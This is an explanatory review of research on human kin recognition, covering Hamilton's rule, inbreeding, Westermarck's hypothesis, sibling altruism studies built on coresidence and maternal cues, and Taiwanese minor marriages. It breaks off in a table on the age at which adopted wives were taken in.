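# How people recognise their kin: shared childhood, maternal care, faces and smell

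## Why do people need cues to know who their relatives are?

Kin recognition is any process by which an animal comes to treat its relatives differently from non-relatives. Biologists have found it in insects, fish, birds, rodents and primates, and have argued for decades over whether humans have evolved mechanisms for it too. People cannot perceive genetic relatedness directly, but they can observe things that have tended to go along with it, such as their own mother caring for a newborn, a child who shares their home year after year, or a face or body odour like those of the family. Researchers call these signs cues. Much of the study of human kin recognition is about which cues people respond to and how those cues affect whom they help and whom they reject as sexual partners.

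### Helping relatives: Hamilton's rule

Relatedness, written r, is the probability that two people share a given gene through recent common descent. A woman got any given gene from one of her parents, and that parent had an even chance of passing the same copy to her full brother, so r between them is 1/2. If he is only her half-brother, through their mother, r is 1/4, because the gene came from their mother in half of all cases, and in those cases he has an even chance of carrying it. For first cousins, r is 1/8. All humans have most of their genes in common through remote ancestry, but r counts only what relatives share over and above the rest of the population (Jones 2025, *Extraordinary siblings*).

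In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed why relatedness should matter for behaviour. A gene that inclines its carrier to help others can spread even if helping reduces the carrier's own reproduction, provided the recipients are likely enough to carry the same gene. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping when r × b > c, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b is the recipient's gain in reproductive output, and c is the helper's loss. Biologists call an individual's total effect on the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and through the relatives it helps, its inclusive fitness.

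Suppose that a favour lowers a woman's own fitness by one unit and raises her brother's by three. If he is a full brother, the favour adds 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 units to her inclusive fitness, so she gains half a unit overall. If he is a half-brother, it adds only 0.75, and she loses a quarter of a unit. If he is unrelated to her, she loses the whole unit. Helping a full sibling raises her inclusive fitness when the sibling's benefit is more than twice her loss, but helping a half-sibling does so only when the benefit is more than four times her loss. Between those two thresholds, whether she gains or loses depends on which kind of sibling he is, and she cannot work that out from the favour itself.

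Jones adds a complication peculiar to humans, who hold one another to social norms. Suppose two sisters each give their brother a benefit b at a cost c to themselves, and each helps only because the other insists on it. For each sister, the arrangement costs c plus half of her sister's c, and returns half of the 2b that their brother receives. She therefore benefits overall when b exceeds 1.5c, whereas if she acted alone, b would have to exceed 2c. Jones expresses the difference as an "effective" relatedness of about 0.67 instead of 0.5. Norms can therefore increase help among kin, but the sisters still have to know that he is their brother.

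Animals can sometimes help their kin without recognising them. Hamilton pointed out that where animals settle near their birthplace, their neighbours are mostly relatives, so an animal that helps whoever is nearby will mostly help kin. Recognising kin becomes worthwhile where relatives and non-relatives mix. Pike, Cornwallis and Griffin (2021), in *Why don't all animals avoid inbreeding?*, cite evidence that animals actively favour kin only in species whose members often meet both.

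### Avoiding relatives as mates: inbreeding depression

The second reason to tell kin from non-kin is inbreeding depression, the lower survival and health of children whose parents are close relatives. It arises mainly from recessive genes that do harm only in people who have two copies. Suppose a grandparent has one copy of such a gene, which one person in a hundred carries. The grandparent's son has a 1 in 2 chance of inheriting it. If he has a child with an unrelated woman, she has a 1 in 100 chance of being a carrier, and two carriers have a 1 in 4 chance of having an affected child, so the child's risk is about 1 in 800. If he has a child with his sister, who also had a 1 in 2 chance of inheriting the gene, the risk is 1 in 16, fifty times higher.

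The same arithmetic applies to every harmful recessive variant in the family. Geneticists summarise it with the inbreeding coefficient, f, the probability that a person's two copies of a gene are identical by descent. For the child of a brother and sister, or of a parent and child, f is 1/4, so on average a quarter of that child's genome consists of two copies of the same ancestral DNA. For the child of first cousins, f is 1/16.

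How much illness and early death inbreeding causes depends on which harmful recessives the family carries. *Does morality have a biological basis?* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2003) cites clinical work that found far higher rates of harmful recessives in the children of incest. It also suggests that inbreeding may increase the risk of infection, since parasites spread more easily among genetically uniform hosts. The harm is hard to measure in wild animals. Pike and colleagues could estimate it numerically for only 16 of their 41 species, and the estimates varied enormously.

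The two uses of kin recognition require opposite responses to the same person, such as helping a sister more than other people but desiring her less. Dorsey and Rosenthal, in *A taste for the familiar*, call the second requirement "domain-specific antipathy", an aversion to mating with kin that does not extend to feeding, grooming or protection. An animal that simply disliked familiar or similar individuals would avoid inbreeding but lose its closest allies.

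### How other animals do it

Animals identify their kin in several ways. The simplest relies on place. A parent bird that feeds whatever chick sits in its nest will nearly always feed its own. Another relies on association, where an animal treats those it grew up with as kin, wherever it later meets them. In the third, phenotype matching, an animal compares another individual's smell, appearance or call with a template, which may come from its own body or from relatives it already knows. Theorists add a fourth possibility, a gene that produces both a recognisable mark and a tendency to favour others who have the mark.

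Warren Holmes and Paul Sherman separated the effects of association and matching in Belding's ground squirrels by moving newborn pups between mothers, so that some siblings grew up apart and some unrelated pups grew up together. Later they put pairs together and watched how much they fought. Pairs from the same nest fought little whether or not they were siblings, as association predicts. But sisters who had grown up apart also fought less than unrelated females who had grown up apart, probably because they recognised each other by scent. The squirrels secrete odours that are more alike among kin, and they spend longer sniffing the scent of non-kin. Females can even distinguish full sisters from maternal half-sisters in the same litter, where every pup has had the same nest and mother, so they apparently use their own odour as part of the template. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*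 likewise summarises the rodent work as showing that relatives adjust both friendly behaviour and hostility towards each other even when they have grown up apart.

In other mammals, the template for recognising kin seems to come from the family. Some species respond to the smell of MHC genes, a highly variable set of immune-system genes. Lieberman and her co-authors note that these animals appear to learn the MHC types of those around them in early life and compare newcomers with them. If so, even recognising kin by matching smells depends on association, since it works only if the animals a young one grew up with really were its kin.

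An animal's ability to recognise its kin also depends on what it has had the chance to observe, and maternity is much easier to observe than paternity. *Multiple mechanisms for inbreeding avoidance used simultaneously in a wild ape* reports that, among 1,248 male–female pairs of known kinship, close kin made up 45.9% of the pairs but accounted for only 22.7% of copulations. Mothers and sons avoided each other most strongly, and avoidance was statistically significant for every class of maternal kin. Fathers and daughters mated 45.1% less often than their shared residence would predict, and paternal siblings 37.6% less often, but neither difference was statistically significant.

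### Do animals avoid inbreeding at all?

Animals seem to avoid inbreeding less often than its harms would lead one to expect. A 2021 meta-analysis pooled 139 studies of 88 species, from 40 years of research in which animals could choose between related and unrelated mates. In *Incest isn't a taboo in the animal kingdom, new study shows*, de Boer and Vega Trejo (2021) report that their analysis found no general tendency to prefer non-relatives. Only 17% of the studies found avoidance. If anything, the published research exaggerated it. Cosmos' *Animals don't mind inbreeding* reports that the studies that found avoidance tended to be smaller and less certain, while larger studies found no tendency either way.

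Several explanations make this less puzzling. Mating with a relative passes on a larger share of an animal's genes, which can offset part of the harm. Populations with a long history of inbreeding may already have lost their most harmful recessive gene variants. Dorsey and Rosenthal add that an animal must above all choose a mate of its own species, which favours partners that resemble itself. A strong preference for similar partners is hard to reconcile with avoiding the most similar ones.

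Pike and colleagues studied 41 wild species, excluding humans and laboratory populations, and compared how closely related actual mates were with how closely related the average male and female were in the same population. If animals mate without regard to kinship, the two figures should rise together one for one, giving a slope of one. In the 34 species classed as having inbreeding depression, the estimated slope was 0.21, and mates remained nearly unrelated even where the population was full of relatives. In the seven species without it, the slope was 0.55 and statistically indistinguishable from one, though the uncertainty was very wide with so few species. The team also assumed inbreeding depression in species where nobody had looked for it. They conclude that choosing mates by kinship evolves only where inbreeding does harm and adult relatives regularly meet. Elsewhere, one sex leaves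 home before breeding or relatives seldom meet, so animals don't need to choose mates by kinship.

The two results conflict less than their headlines suggest. The 88-species analysis covered explicit tests of mate choice, as Wilcox notes in *Incest Isn't Taboo in Nature*, and these were mostly done in laboratories. Pike and colleagues measured which animals paired up in the wild. Avoidance should evolve in humans, because adult brothers and sisters commonly live near each other and any children they had together would suffer. Yet de Boer told Cosmos that the meta-analysis found no evidence that humans prefer to avoid inbreeding either. The human studies behind that remark showed people photographs of faces that researchers had digitally altered to look more or less like kin. These studies test responses to facial resemblance. They cannot detect an aversion that depends on having grown up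 with someone, because the participants had not grown up with the people pictured.

### Westermarck and Freud

In 1891, before genetics was a science, the Finnish scholar Edvard Westermarck proposed that children who grow up in close contact develop sexual indifference or aversion towards each other. He argued that natural selection favoured this response because children who live together are usually close relatives, so it would prevent harmful unions without anyone needing to know who was related to whom. He also thought that moral condemnation of incest and the rules against it grew out of this feeling.

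In *Totem and Taboo*, Sigmund Freud argued that a child's first sexual wishes are for members of its own family and that the incest taboo exists to suppress them. He relied on the anthropologist James Frazer's point that the law has no need to forbid what nobody wants to do, so a severe prohibition is evidence of a strong desire. This inference is weaker than it sounds, because a community may well forbid what most of its members find repellent, either to express that feeling or to restrain the few who lack it. Claude Lévi-Strauss and many other social scientists accepted less of Freud's psychology, but on Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides' reading they agreed with him that sexual attraction is fairly indiscriminate until culture directs it away from the family.

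Those three authors side firmly with Westermarck and summarise his opponents only briefly, but their summary does show where the theories make different predictions that can be tested. If Westermarck is right, the strength of a person's sexual aversion to someone should depend on whether the two grew up together, even if they are unrelated. This is why later researchers studied unrelated children who had shared a kibbutz nursery or a Taiwanese household. If the aversion comes entirely from a shared cultural rule, years of living together should make no difference to it. Freud's account centres on the relation between parent and child, so it gives no reason to expect years spent with a sibling to matter.

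### Why parents' words and personal experience are not enough

Parents tell their children who their relatives are, but children may still need other cues because their interests differ from their parents'. A mother is related to each of her children by 1/2, so by Hamilton's rule she gains whenever one of them gives another a benefit larger than its cost. The child who helps gains only if the benefit is more than twice the cost, or more than four times for a half-sibling. When the benefit falls between the mother's threshold and the child's, she gains from help that the child does better to withhold. She can encourage such help by calling a half-brother simply "your brother". Jones describes the same conflict in animals whose grown daughters stay to help at the nest. A mother is more closely related to her own young than to her grandchildren, so she benefits if her daughter rears siblings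 instead of offspring.

Kin terms are also imprecise, even when people use them sincerely. English speakers call both a mother's sister (r = 1/4) and an uncle's wife (normally r = 0) "aunt", and some societies extend the word for sibling to much more distant relatives. Even so, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides cite estimates that the kinship people report matches genetic kinship in 95–98% of cases in populations like their Californian student sample. Yet among those students, beliefs about who was a full, half, step or adoptive sibling did not predict how wrong they judged incest to be once the researchers controlled for years of living together. This result is only suggestive, because the comparison included just 112 students and their beliefs were closely correlated with shared years.

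Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) argue in *The architecture of human kin detection* that a child could not, even in principle, learn from experience which cues indicate kinship. To learn that a cue predicts something, a learner has to compare the cue with the thing it predicts. A child can learn which berries are bad because the stomach ache arrives within hours. To learn that sharing a home predicts kinship, the child would already need to know which people were its relatives, and then it would not need the cue. The child can't learn from the consequences of its mistakes either. Helping a stranger's child feels no different from helping a brother, and the loss shows up only as fewer copies of one's genes in later generations. A sick baby might reveal an incestuous union, but by then the harm is done, and the babies of unrelated parents also fall sick. A parent could in principle teach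 the child who its relatives are, but the parent's interests differ from the child's.

The argument is only that the link between cue and kinship must be in place beforehand. It does not identify the cue or imply that people are born knowing their relatives, since each child must still learn from experience which individuals fit the cue. The proposed origin of the link is natural selection, over many generations in which people who responded to a good cue left more descendants. In the proposed model, the mind combines the cues it registers into an internal estimate of relatedness for each familiar person, called the kinship index.

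According to a 2003 paper, natural selection could only have favoured a cue that predicted relatedness, stayed stable across generations and was easy to detect. A cue's usefulness would also have differed between family members. An older child can see its mother give birth to and nurse a younger sibling, but the younger child was not alive to see her do the same for the older one and has to rely on other cues.

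## How do brothers and sisters come to treat each other as kin?

The most detailed account of sibling recognition is the model that Lieberman and colleagues published in 2007. In the first stage, cue monitoring, a growing child registers two cues about each familiar person. One is maternal perinatal association (MPA), seeing one's own mother care for that person as a newborn. The other is coresidence duration, the number of years the two live in the same household before the child turns 18. A "kinship estimator" then converts these cues into a kinship index for that person, which adjusts two separate sets of motives. A high index makes the child more willing to help the person and, with maturity, more averse to sex with them. The model also allows for other cues, such as facial resemblance and MHC genes.

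Both cues depend on how mothers raise children. Hunter-gatherer newborns live on their mother's milk, so a baby that a child sees its mother nursing is very probably the child's brother or sister. The younger of two siblings cannot use this cue and has to rely on coresidence. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Kin Detection*, a plain-language summary by the same researchers, explains why coresidence should work. Hunter-gatherer bands split into smaller groups and later rejoin, and when they split, children stay with their parents, especially their mothers. So the more time two children have spent together while growing up, the more likely they are to be close kin. Parental care tapers off only in late adolescence, so the model counts all the years of coresidence up to about age 18.

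The model's most distinctive prediction is that coresidence should matter much less where MPA is present. Suppose, for illustration, that living together for many years is five times as common among siblings as among other children. A younger child with no other evidence starts with even odds that the older child in the house is a sibling. Years of living together raise the odds to 5 to 1, and the probability from 50% to 83%. An older child who watched its mother nurse the baby has MPA, and might start with odds of 99 to 1. The same years raise those odds to 495 to 1, but the probability only from 99% to 99.8%. An estimator that weighted each cue by how much it added would therefore rely on coresidence to identify older siblings and nearly ignore it for younger ones. Lieberman and colleagues made a less definite prediction, that coresidence would count "far less than MPA, and perhaps not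 at all" when a child had both cues.

### The 2007 study

Researchers cannot assign children to families at random, so Lieberman and colleagues relied on existing differences between families. More than 600 people, mostly of college age, answered questions about each of their siblings, including the sibling's age, whether the sibling was full, half, step or adoptive, and at what ages they had lived together. Maternal perinatal association (MPA) was scored 1 if the participant had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and was certain that they had the same biological mother, and 0 otherwise.

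Lieberman and colleagues used birth order, residence and a shared mother to infer whether a participant had seen the mother care for the baby, instead of recording it directly. The score also depends on a belief about kinship, since participants who doubted that they and their sibling had the same mother scored 0. This makes it harder to separate the effect of seeing the care from that of knowing one's family tree.

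The study had four outcome measures:

- **Altruism.** 154 students reported how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. The two answers added up to a score from 0 to 16.
- **Moral opposition to incest.** 186 people ranked 19 acts by how wrong they were, including sex and marriage between a brother and sister. The analysis covered only the 74 who had exactly one sibling of the opposite sex. These appear to be the judgements that Lieberman and colleagues had already analysed in another way in 2003.
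- **Rated disgust.** 455 people rated how disgusting they would find kissing or having sex with their own sibling. Nearly all the women gave the highest possible rating, so the analysis used only the 191 men.
- **Ranked disgust.** 375 people ranked eight acts, some of them sexual contact with a family member, on a scale from 1 to 50. The analysis used the 243 who had one opposite-sex sibling.

The table shows how strongly coresidence duration correlated with each measure. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

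| Measure | Correlation with coresidence, MPA absent | Correlation with coresidence, MPA present |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | .41 (185 sibling pairs) | .05 (102 pairs) |
| Moral opposition to incest | .38 (47 people) | −.01 (27 people) |
| Disgust, rated (men) | .24 (156 pairs) | −.18 (90 pairs) |
| Disgust, ranked | .33 (114 people) | −.10 (129 people) |

People who had not seen their mother caring for a sibling as a newborn (maternal perinatal association, or MPA) helped that sibling more and felt more averse to incest the longer they had lived together. With MPA, the number of years made no difference, and altruism was high, averaging 8.5 compared with 7.0 without MPA. The two groups' scores were equal at 14 to 18 years of living together (the Center for Evolutionary Psychology gives 14 to 16). A younger sibling therefore had to live with an older brother or sister for most of childhood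 before helping them as much as older siblings helped a baby they had lived with from birth.

The statistical support for this difference is uneven. Lieberman and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction, and "directed" tests, which allow 4 of the usual 5 percentage points of error in the predicted direction and 1 in the other. The choice of test doesn't matter for the altruism correlation of .41, which chance would almost never produce, but it matters more for the claim that MPA changes the effect of coresidence. For altruism, their directed test of this interaction gave P = .03, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this strong about 3 times in 100. A two-tailed test of the same statistic gives about .05. The interaction is significant on either test for the two disgust measures, but on neither for moral opposition, where the sample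 was only 74 people.

Some participants also reported on several siblings, and those answers are not independent. Lieberman and colleagues repeated the altruism analysis with one randomly chosen sibling per person and concluded that the effect sizes were unchanged. This holds without MPA, where the correlation was .43. With MPA the correlation was .18, and the difference between the two is no longer clearly significant in a sample of 154.

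The model also predicts that MPA should increase altruism. Among 128 pairs in which the participant was the older sibling, MPA correlated .32 with altruism, and .22 after controlling for coresidence. Coresidence correlated .24 with altruism, but only .04 after controlling for MPA. The combination of a shared mother and coresidence from birth also predicted altruism better than either did alone. But only about one older sibling in six lacked MPA, and nearly all of those were describing a step-sibling or a half-sibling through their father. Comparing older siblings with and without MPA is therefore nearly the same as comparing siblings who share a mother with siblings who do not.

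### Family stability, generosity and early childhood

Years spent with a sibling might reflect something else about a family, such as its stability or religion. Lieberman and colleagues tested this by looking at same-sex siblings. A traditional upbringing should lead people to condemn incest whether they grew up with brothers or sisters, but the threat of incest arises only with an opposite-sex sibling. Years spent with an opposite-sex sibling correlated .38 with moral opposition to incest, while years spent with a same-sex sibling correlated −.01. Altruism rose with years spent together for siblings of either sex, as the model predicts. The test is well designed, but the same-sex figure comes from only 30 people, and the difference between the two correlations is only borderline significant.

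Coresidence was also unrelated to how generous participants considered themselves in general, so those who had lived longest with their siblings were not simply kinder to everyone. People who had lived longer with an opposite-sex sibling also judged incest between mother and son more harshly, which the model does not predict. Lieberman and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect, because children who live with their siblings for many years usually live with their mother for many years too.

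Earlier researchers had proposed that sexual aversion depends on an early period of childhood, after which living together has little effect. In the 2007 data, the total number of years predicted three of the four outcomes after the researchers controlled for how old the sibling was when the two began living together. The fourth, ranked disgust, depended more on starting age than on total years. The two are hard to separate because a child who starts living with a sibling late has fewer years left before 18. Total years and the participant's own starting age had a correlation between −.79 and −.92. Lieberman and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a different sample to settle the question.

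### Cues or knowledge of the family?

A simpler explanation could account for much the same pattern. People know who their full, half and step-siblings are, and may help full siblings most and step-siblings least. Among pairs with MPA, every sibling shares the participant's mother, so the type of sibling varies little. Years of coresidence in these pairs vary mainly with the age gap, since someone who was ten when a sister was born can live with her for at most eight years before turning 18. Among pairs without MPA, the siblings who lived with participants for only a few years are often step-siblings or paternal half-siblings. Coresidence would then correlate with altruism only where MPA was absent, even if people had no kinship estimator.

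If this explanation were right, coresidence should predict nothing once researchers control for what participants believe about their siblings. Among participants with older siblings, coresidence still predicted all three measures of sexual aversion, with correlations between .17 and .33, whereas beliefs predicted none of them after controlling for coresidence. For altruism, beliefs were the better predictor for these participants, with a remaining correlation of .29, compared with a marginally significant .12 for coresidence. Lieberman and colleagues summarise the results by saying that coresidence predicted outcomes better than beliefs, but that holds only for the aversion measures. They also found that coresidence predicted altruism and disgust even towards step- and adoptive siblings, but this is based on 22 and 16 pairs.

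Birth order is another difficulty, because only the older of two siblings can see their mother caring for the other as a newborn (maternal perinatal association, or MPA). Older children may also help younger ones simply because younger children need more help. The best way to separate the effects of MPA and birth order would be to test whether older siblings without MPA respond to coresidence as younger siblings do, but the 2007 study had too few of them for a reliable answer. Splitting its sample into older and younger participants, ignoring MPA, gave much the same pattern as splitting it by MPA.

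### Six samples in four countries

*Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures* (Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues, 2016) tested the altruism results more widely, using six samples from California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina. Lieberman was one of the four researchers, so this was not an independent test of the original claim.

Most participants were students. They rated, for example, how willing they would be to lend a sibling $1,000, give up a kidney, or interrupt their own life for a year to pay for the sibling's education. The sample from Dominica came from a remote coastal village of about 600 people, most of whom grew fruit and vegetables for their own use. Breastfeeding was common there, and about a fifth of families included children by more than one father. An interviewer paid each participant 10 Eastern Caribbean dollars,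 then asked how willing they would be to give a sibling half of it, nurse the sibling through an illness, or serve some of the sibling's jail sentence.

| Sample | Sibling pairs | Correlation of coresidence with altruism, MPA absent | Correlation, MPA present | P for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, study 1 | 294 | .50 | −.10 | .023 |
| California, study 2 | 234 | .47 | −.11 | .001 |
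| Hawaii | 245 | .63 | −.28 | under .001 |
| Dominica | 133 | .35 | −.28 | .016 |
| Belgium | 249 | .41 | −.03 | under .001 |
| Argentina | 201 | .19 | −.06 | .093 |

In all but the Argentine sample, Sznycer and colleagues calculated the correlations from a random half of the pairs, to limit the influence of people who reported on several siblings. The interaction column comes from models that used all the pairs and allowed general altruism to vary between participants. The tests are two-sided, so the result does not depend on the one-tailed and directed tests used in 2007.

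The estimates for Hawaii show what the interaction means in practice. Altruism is measured there on a scale where 0 is the sample average and the standard deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ, is 0.87. With MPA counted as 1 if present and 0 if absent, the rounded model is:

altruism = −0.93 + 1.51 × MPA + 0.07 × years − 0.09 × MPA × years

- Without MPA, after 5 years together: −0.93 + 0.35 = −0.58.
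- Without MPA, after 18 years: −0.93 + 1.26 = 0.33.
- With MPA, after 5 years: −0.93 + 1.51 + 0.35 − 0.45 = 0.48.
- With MPA, after 18 years: −0.93 + 1.51 + 1.26 − 1.62 = 0.22.

The extra 13 years of living together raise altruism by 0.91, or about one standard deviation, without MPA, but lower it by 0.26 with MPA. A younger sibling whom the participant had lived with from birth, but for only five years, received more altruism than an older sibling who had been there throughout the participant's childhood. Altruism is equal with and without MPA at just under 17 years of living together, which is within the range found in 2007. The same calculation for the other samples gives between 14 and 20 years, although rounding makes these figures approximate.

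With MPA, the correlation was slightly negative in all six samples, although the Hawaiian figure is sensitive to rounding. The model does not account for this decline, but the age gap may explain it. An older sibling who had spent few years with a younger one was usually much older, and in the combined student samples people were more altruistic towards younger siblings when the age gap was larger.

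### How many independent replications?

The first Californian sample in the 2016 paper by Sznycer and colleagues probably comes from the 2007 study. The 2007 altruism participants were 16 to 21 years old (mean 18.44, standard deviation 0.82), and Sznycer and colleagues give the same figures for their first study. Both groups answered the same two questions, about favours in the past month and donating a kidney. The 2016 means for those questions, 2.12 and 5.46, add up to 7.58, while the combined mean in 2007 was 7.57. The sample sizes differ slightly (154 students and 287 pairs in 2007, 163 students and 294 pairs in 2016), but different rules for excluding incomplete answers could explain this. Sznycer and colleagues describe the study as a replication without saying whether the students were new. The match is too close to treat the sample as independent, which leaves five replications, four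 of them statistically significant.

The exception was Argentina, where the interaction was only marginally significant. The study there differed from the others. Participants reported on just one sibling, and MPA meant only that the two had lived in the same home during the sibling's first year; the study didn't ask whether they shared a mother. The single altruism question asked how far the sibling could count on them for help. The average answer was 8.57 out of 9, so there was little room for any cue to raise it. Sznycer and colleagues also consider a less favourable explanation, that participants who rate several siblings may compare them with one another and exaggerate the differences. In that case, the smaller Argentine effect would be closer to the truth.

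### Stated relatedness and altruism

The 2016 samples were large enough to test the family-knowledge explanation again. Sznycer and colleagues combined samples that had answered the same questions, pairing the first Californian sample with Belgium (542 pairs) and the second with Hawaii (478 pairs). They then controlled for participants' stated relatedness to each sibling, the age gap and the country. The interaction between MPA and coresidence remained strong in both sets, which is better evidence against a pure knowledge effect than the 2007 study provided.

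Stated relatedness also had a separate effect in both sets. In the first, a full sibling scored 0.5 higher than a step-sibling with the same MPA status and years of coresidence. Without MPA, about 17 years of living together would produce the same difference, at the rounded estimate of 0.03 a year. In the second set, the difference was 0.38, equivalent to about eight years. Knowing that someone is a full sibling therefore seems to matter for altruism, at least when people report it on a questionnaire. To account for this, the model would have to either add beliefs as another input to the kinship index or let them influence altruism separately.

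### Does seeing one's father with a newborn matter?

Maternal perinatal association (MPA), the cue of seeing one's mother care for a newborn, doesn't distinguish full siblings from half siblings. A child who sees its mother nurse a baby learns that the two children share a mother, but not whether they share a father, so their relatedness (r) could be 1/2 or 1/4. Sznycer and colleagues therefore examined the paternal version of the cue (PPA) in the five studies that had recorded it. They scored it like MPA, with the biological father in place of the mother. They expected PPA to have a weaker effect than MPA because a mother's partner is not always the child's biological father.

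PPA did not predict altruism in any of the five samples once MPA was in the model, but MPA still did. Older siblings also did not favour full siblings over maternal half-siblings. In one combined set, their altruism averaged 0.25 towards younger full siblings and 0.39 towards younger maternal half-siblings. In the other, the averages were 0.33 and 0.20, and neither difference was significant. Older siblings were clearly less altruistic towards younger paternal half-siblings and step-siblings, who could not have MPA because they had a different mother. One would expect this pattern from a cue that identifies only the mother.

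The null result for PPA is weak evidence that fathers make no difference. PPA nearly always occurs with MPA, so its separate effect is hard to measure. In the first combined set, 156 younger siblings had both cues, 31 had only MPA and 9 had only PPA. The comparison among siblings with MPA could reliably detect only an effect of about half a standard deviation or more. Earlier work had estimated the effect of MPA at about 0.4, and Sznycer and colleagues expected any PPA effect to be smaller.

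Differences between types of sibling were clearer among younger participants, who rely on coresidence. In the same combined set, they had lived for an average of 14.4 years with older full siblings, 10.2 years with maternal half-siblings, 3.6 years with paternal half-siblings and 2.3 years with step-siblings. Altruism fell in the same order, from 0.15 to −0.21, −0.52 and −0.84. The gap in altruism between paternal half-siblings and step-siblings was significant, although the difference in coresidence was not. Sznycer and colleagues suggest that some other cue to shared paternity may explain this gap, though knowing who one's father is would also be enough. There was no such gap in the second combined set.

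### Siblings compared within one person's family

A Finnish study reduces one problem with comparing people from different families. Tanskanen, Danielsbacka and Rotkirch (2021), in *Kin detection cues and sibling relationship quality in adulthood*, used a large population survey of younger and middle-aged Finns instead of a student sample. They looked at how often adult siblings were in contact, how close they felt and how much they helped each other.

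Their method, sibling fixed effects, compares one person's siblings with each other. If a woman lived with one brother for 16 years and with a half-brother for four, the analysis tests whether she is closer to the brother she lived with longer. Anything the same for both relationships, such as her generosity or her parents' wealth, cancels out. The 2007 study could control for such factors only indirectly.

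As in the student samples, longer coresidence and MPA were both associated with better relationships on all three measures. Participants with MPA reported good relationships regardless of coresidence, while those without it reported better relationships the longer they had lived with their sibling. Full siblings reported better relationships than half-siblings. Coresidence partly explained why full siblings felt closer than maternal half-siblings and why they gave each other more help than paternal half-siblings did. This suggests that genetic relatedness affects adult relationships partly through the circumstances in which siblings grow up.

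Fixed effects cannot remove differences between one person's siblings. For instance, the woman in the example knows which brother is her half-brother, and may share more memories with the one she grew up with. The summary of the 2020 working paper, *Relationship quality among younger and middle-aged siblings*, reports a stronger link between coresidence and help among siblings of the same gender, but the published version reports a stronger link among siblings of opposite genders. The main pattern is the same in both versions, but the gender difference needs confirming.

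### Is there a single kinship index?

The studies of altruism do not settle whether the same process governs sexual aversion. Questionnaires measure aversion poorly, particularly in women, almost all of whom chose the strongest rating in 2007. De Smet, Van Speybroeck and Verplaetse (2014), in *The Westermarck effect revisited*, instead measured electrical activity in the facial muscles of Belgian women students. The women looked at sexual and neutral photographs and imagined doing what the photographs showed with their brother or their sexual partner. According to Sznycer and colleagues, the longer a woman had lived with an older brother, the stronger her facial disgust response, and the study also reproduced the interaction between MPA and coresidence. A facial response is harder to adjust to social expectations than a questionnaire answer, though a woman taught to find incest repellent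 might still react to the thought of it.

Lieberman and colleagues argue for a single kinship index partly because the effects of the two cues were not additive. If each cue directly increased altruism and aversion, having both should produce more of each than having one. Because MPA cancelled the effect of coresidence, they infer that some mechanism combines the cues before they influence behaviour. A ceiling effect might be a simpler explanation for the rated-disgust result, since almost three-quarters of the men in that analysis gave the highest possible rating, and a cue cannot raise a score that is already at its maximum. A ceiling is less likely to explain the altruism result, because those scores averaged only 8.5 out of 16 even with MPA.

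Their other argument is that altruism and aversion responded to the cues in the same way, which one shared index would explain. But two separate mechanisms could each have evolved to combine the cues in that way, because the cues carried the same information about relatedness for both purposes. The 2007 study could not easily distinguish the two explanations, since the 154 students who reported on altruism were apparently a different group from the 455 who rated their disgust.

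The Belgian students allow a better test, because the same people answered the altruism questions and took part in the physiological experiment. If one index controls both responses, a woman who is more willing to help her older brother than expected from their years together should also show more disgust than expected. General closeness to him could produce the same link, so the test would also need to measure how warmly she feels towards him.

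## What happens when unrelated children are raised together?

Studies of siblings cannot easily separate the effect of a shared childhood from the effect of knowing who one's kin are, so unrelated children raised together are a better test of Westermarck's hypothesis. The best-known evidence comes from Taiwan, where parents raised unrelated girls as future wives for their sons, and from Israeli kibbutzim, where children grew up in communal nurseries. Smaller studies have looked at cousins who grow up together.

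### Minor marriage in Taiwan

Until the mid-twentieth century, families in most of China could find a wife for a son in two ways. In a major marriage, they waited until he was grown and arranged a match with a young woman, whom he usually met on the wedding day. In a minor marriage, they adopted a small girl and raised her as their future daughter-in-law. Many of these girls arrived as infants, and the boy's mother nursed them. A woman who had borne a son and then a daughter would often give the daughter away and raise her son's wife in her place. Science News' *Mother and Child Disunion* reports that 3,046 mothers in northern Taiwan had given up most of their 6,201 daughters by the time the girls were one.

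In *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem*, the anthropologist Arthur Wolf recalls that when he began fieldwork in northern Taiwan in the late 1950s, nearly half the women over thirty had married in this way. His main evidence comes from household registers. In 1905 the Japanese colonial police interviewed every adult on the island and recorded their dates of birth, adoption and marriage. After that, household and village heads had to report every birth, death, marriage and divorce within ten days. Wolf used these records to reconstruct more than 20,000 marriages.

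Women who had joined their future husband's home early in childhood had 40% fewer children than women in major marriages, and were three times as likely to divorce. Wolf also asked relatives and neighbours about the extramarital affairs of 551 women. By their account, women who had married a childhood companion were more than twice as likely to have had one. Wolf (1970), in *Childhood Association and Sexual Attraction*, had already found the same three differences in a preliminary study. Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, report on over 14,000 marriages in Wolf's data, in which minor marriages produced 20% fewer children than major marriages and ended in divorce 2.5 times as often. These differences are probably smaller because the first set of figures covers only girls who arrived early.

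The girl's age at adoption made a large difference. The table covers women born between 1890 and 1920 in 65 villages and two small towns, except wives who joined the family before their husband was born or whose husband was eight or more years older.

| Wife's age at adoption | Births per 1,000 years of marriage | Fertility/divorce index |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 185 | 122 |
| 1 | 197 | 134 |
| 2 | 210 | 159 |
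| 3 | 229 | 167 |
| 4 | 238 | 176 |
| 5 | 225 | 184 |
| 6 | 235 | 194 |
| 7 | 253 | 218 |
| 8 | 242 | 222 |
| 9 | 266 | 248 |
| 10 | 265 | 220 |

Wolf devised the index in the last column. He subtracted five births for every divorce, so that both divorce and having few children lower the figure. Five is his rough estimate of how many children a divorced woman would have had if she had stayed married. Divorce carried such a stigma that few unhappy couples considered it, and he thought that those who did were probably the most averse to each other.

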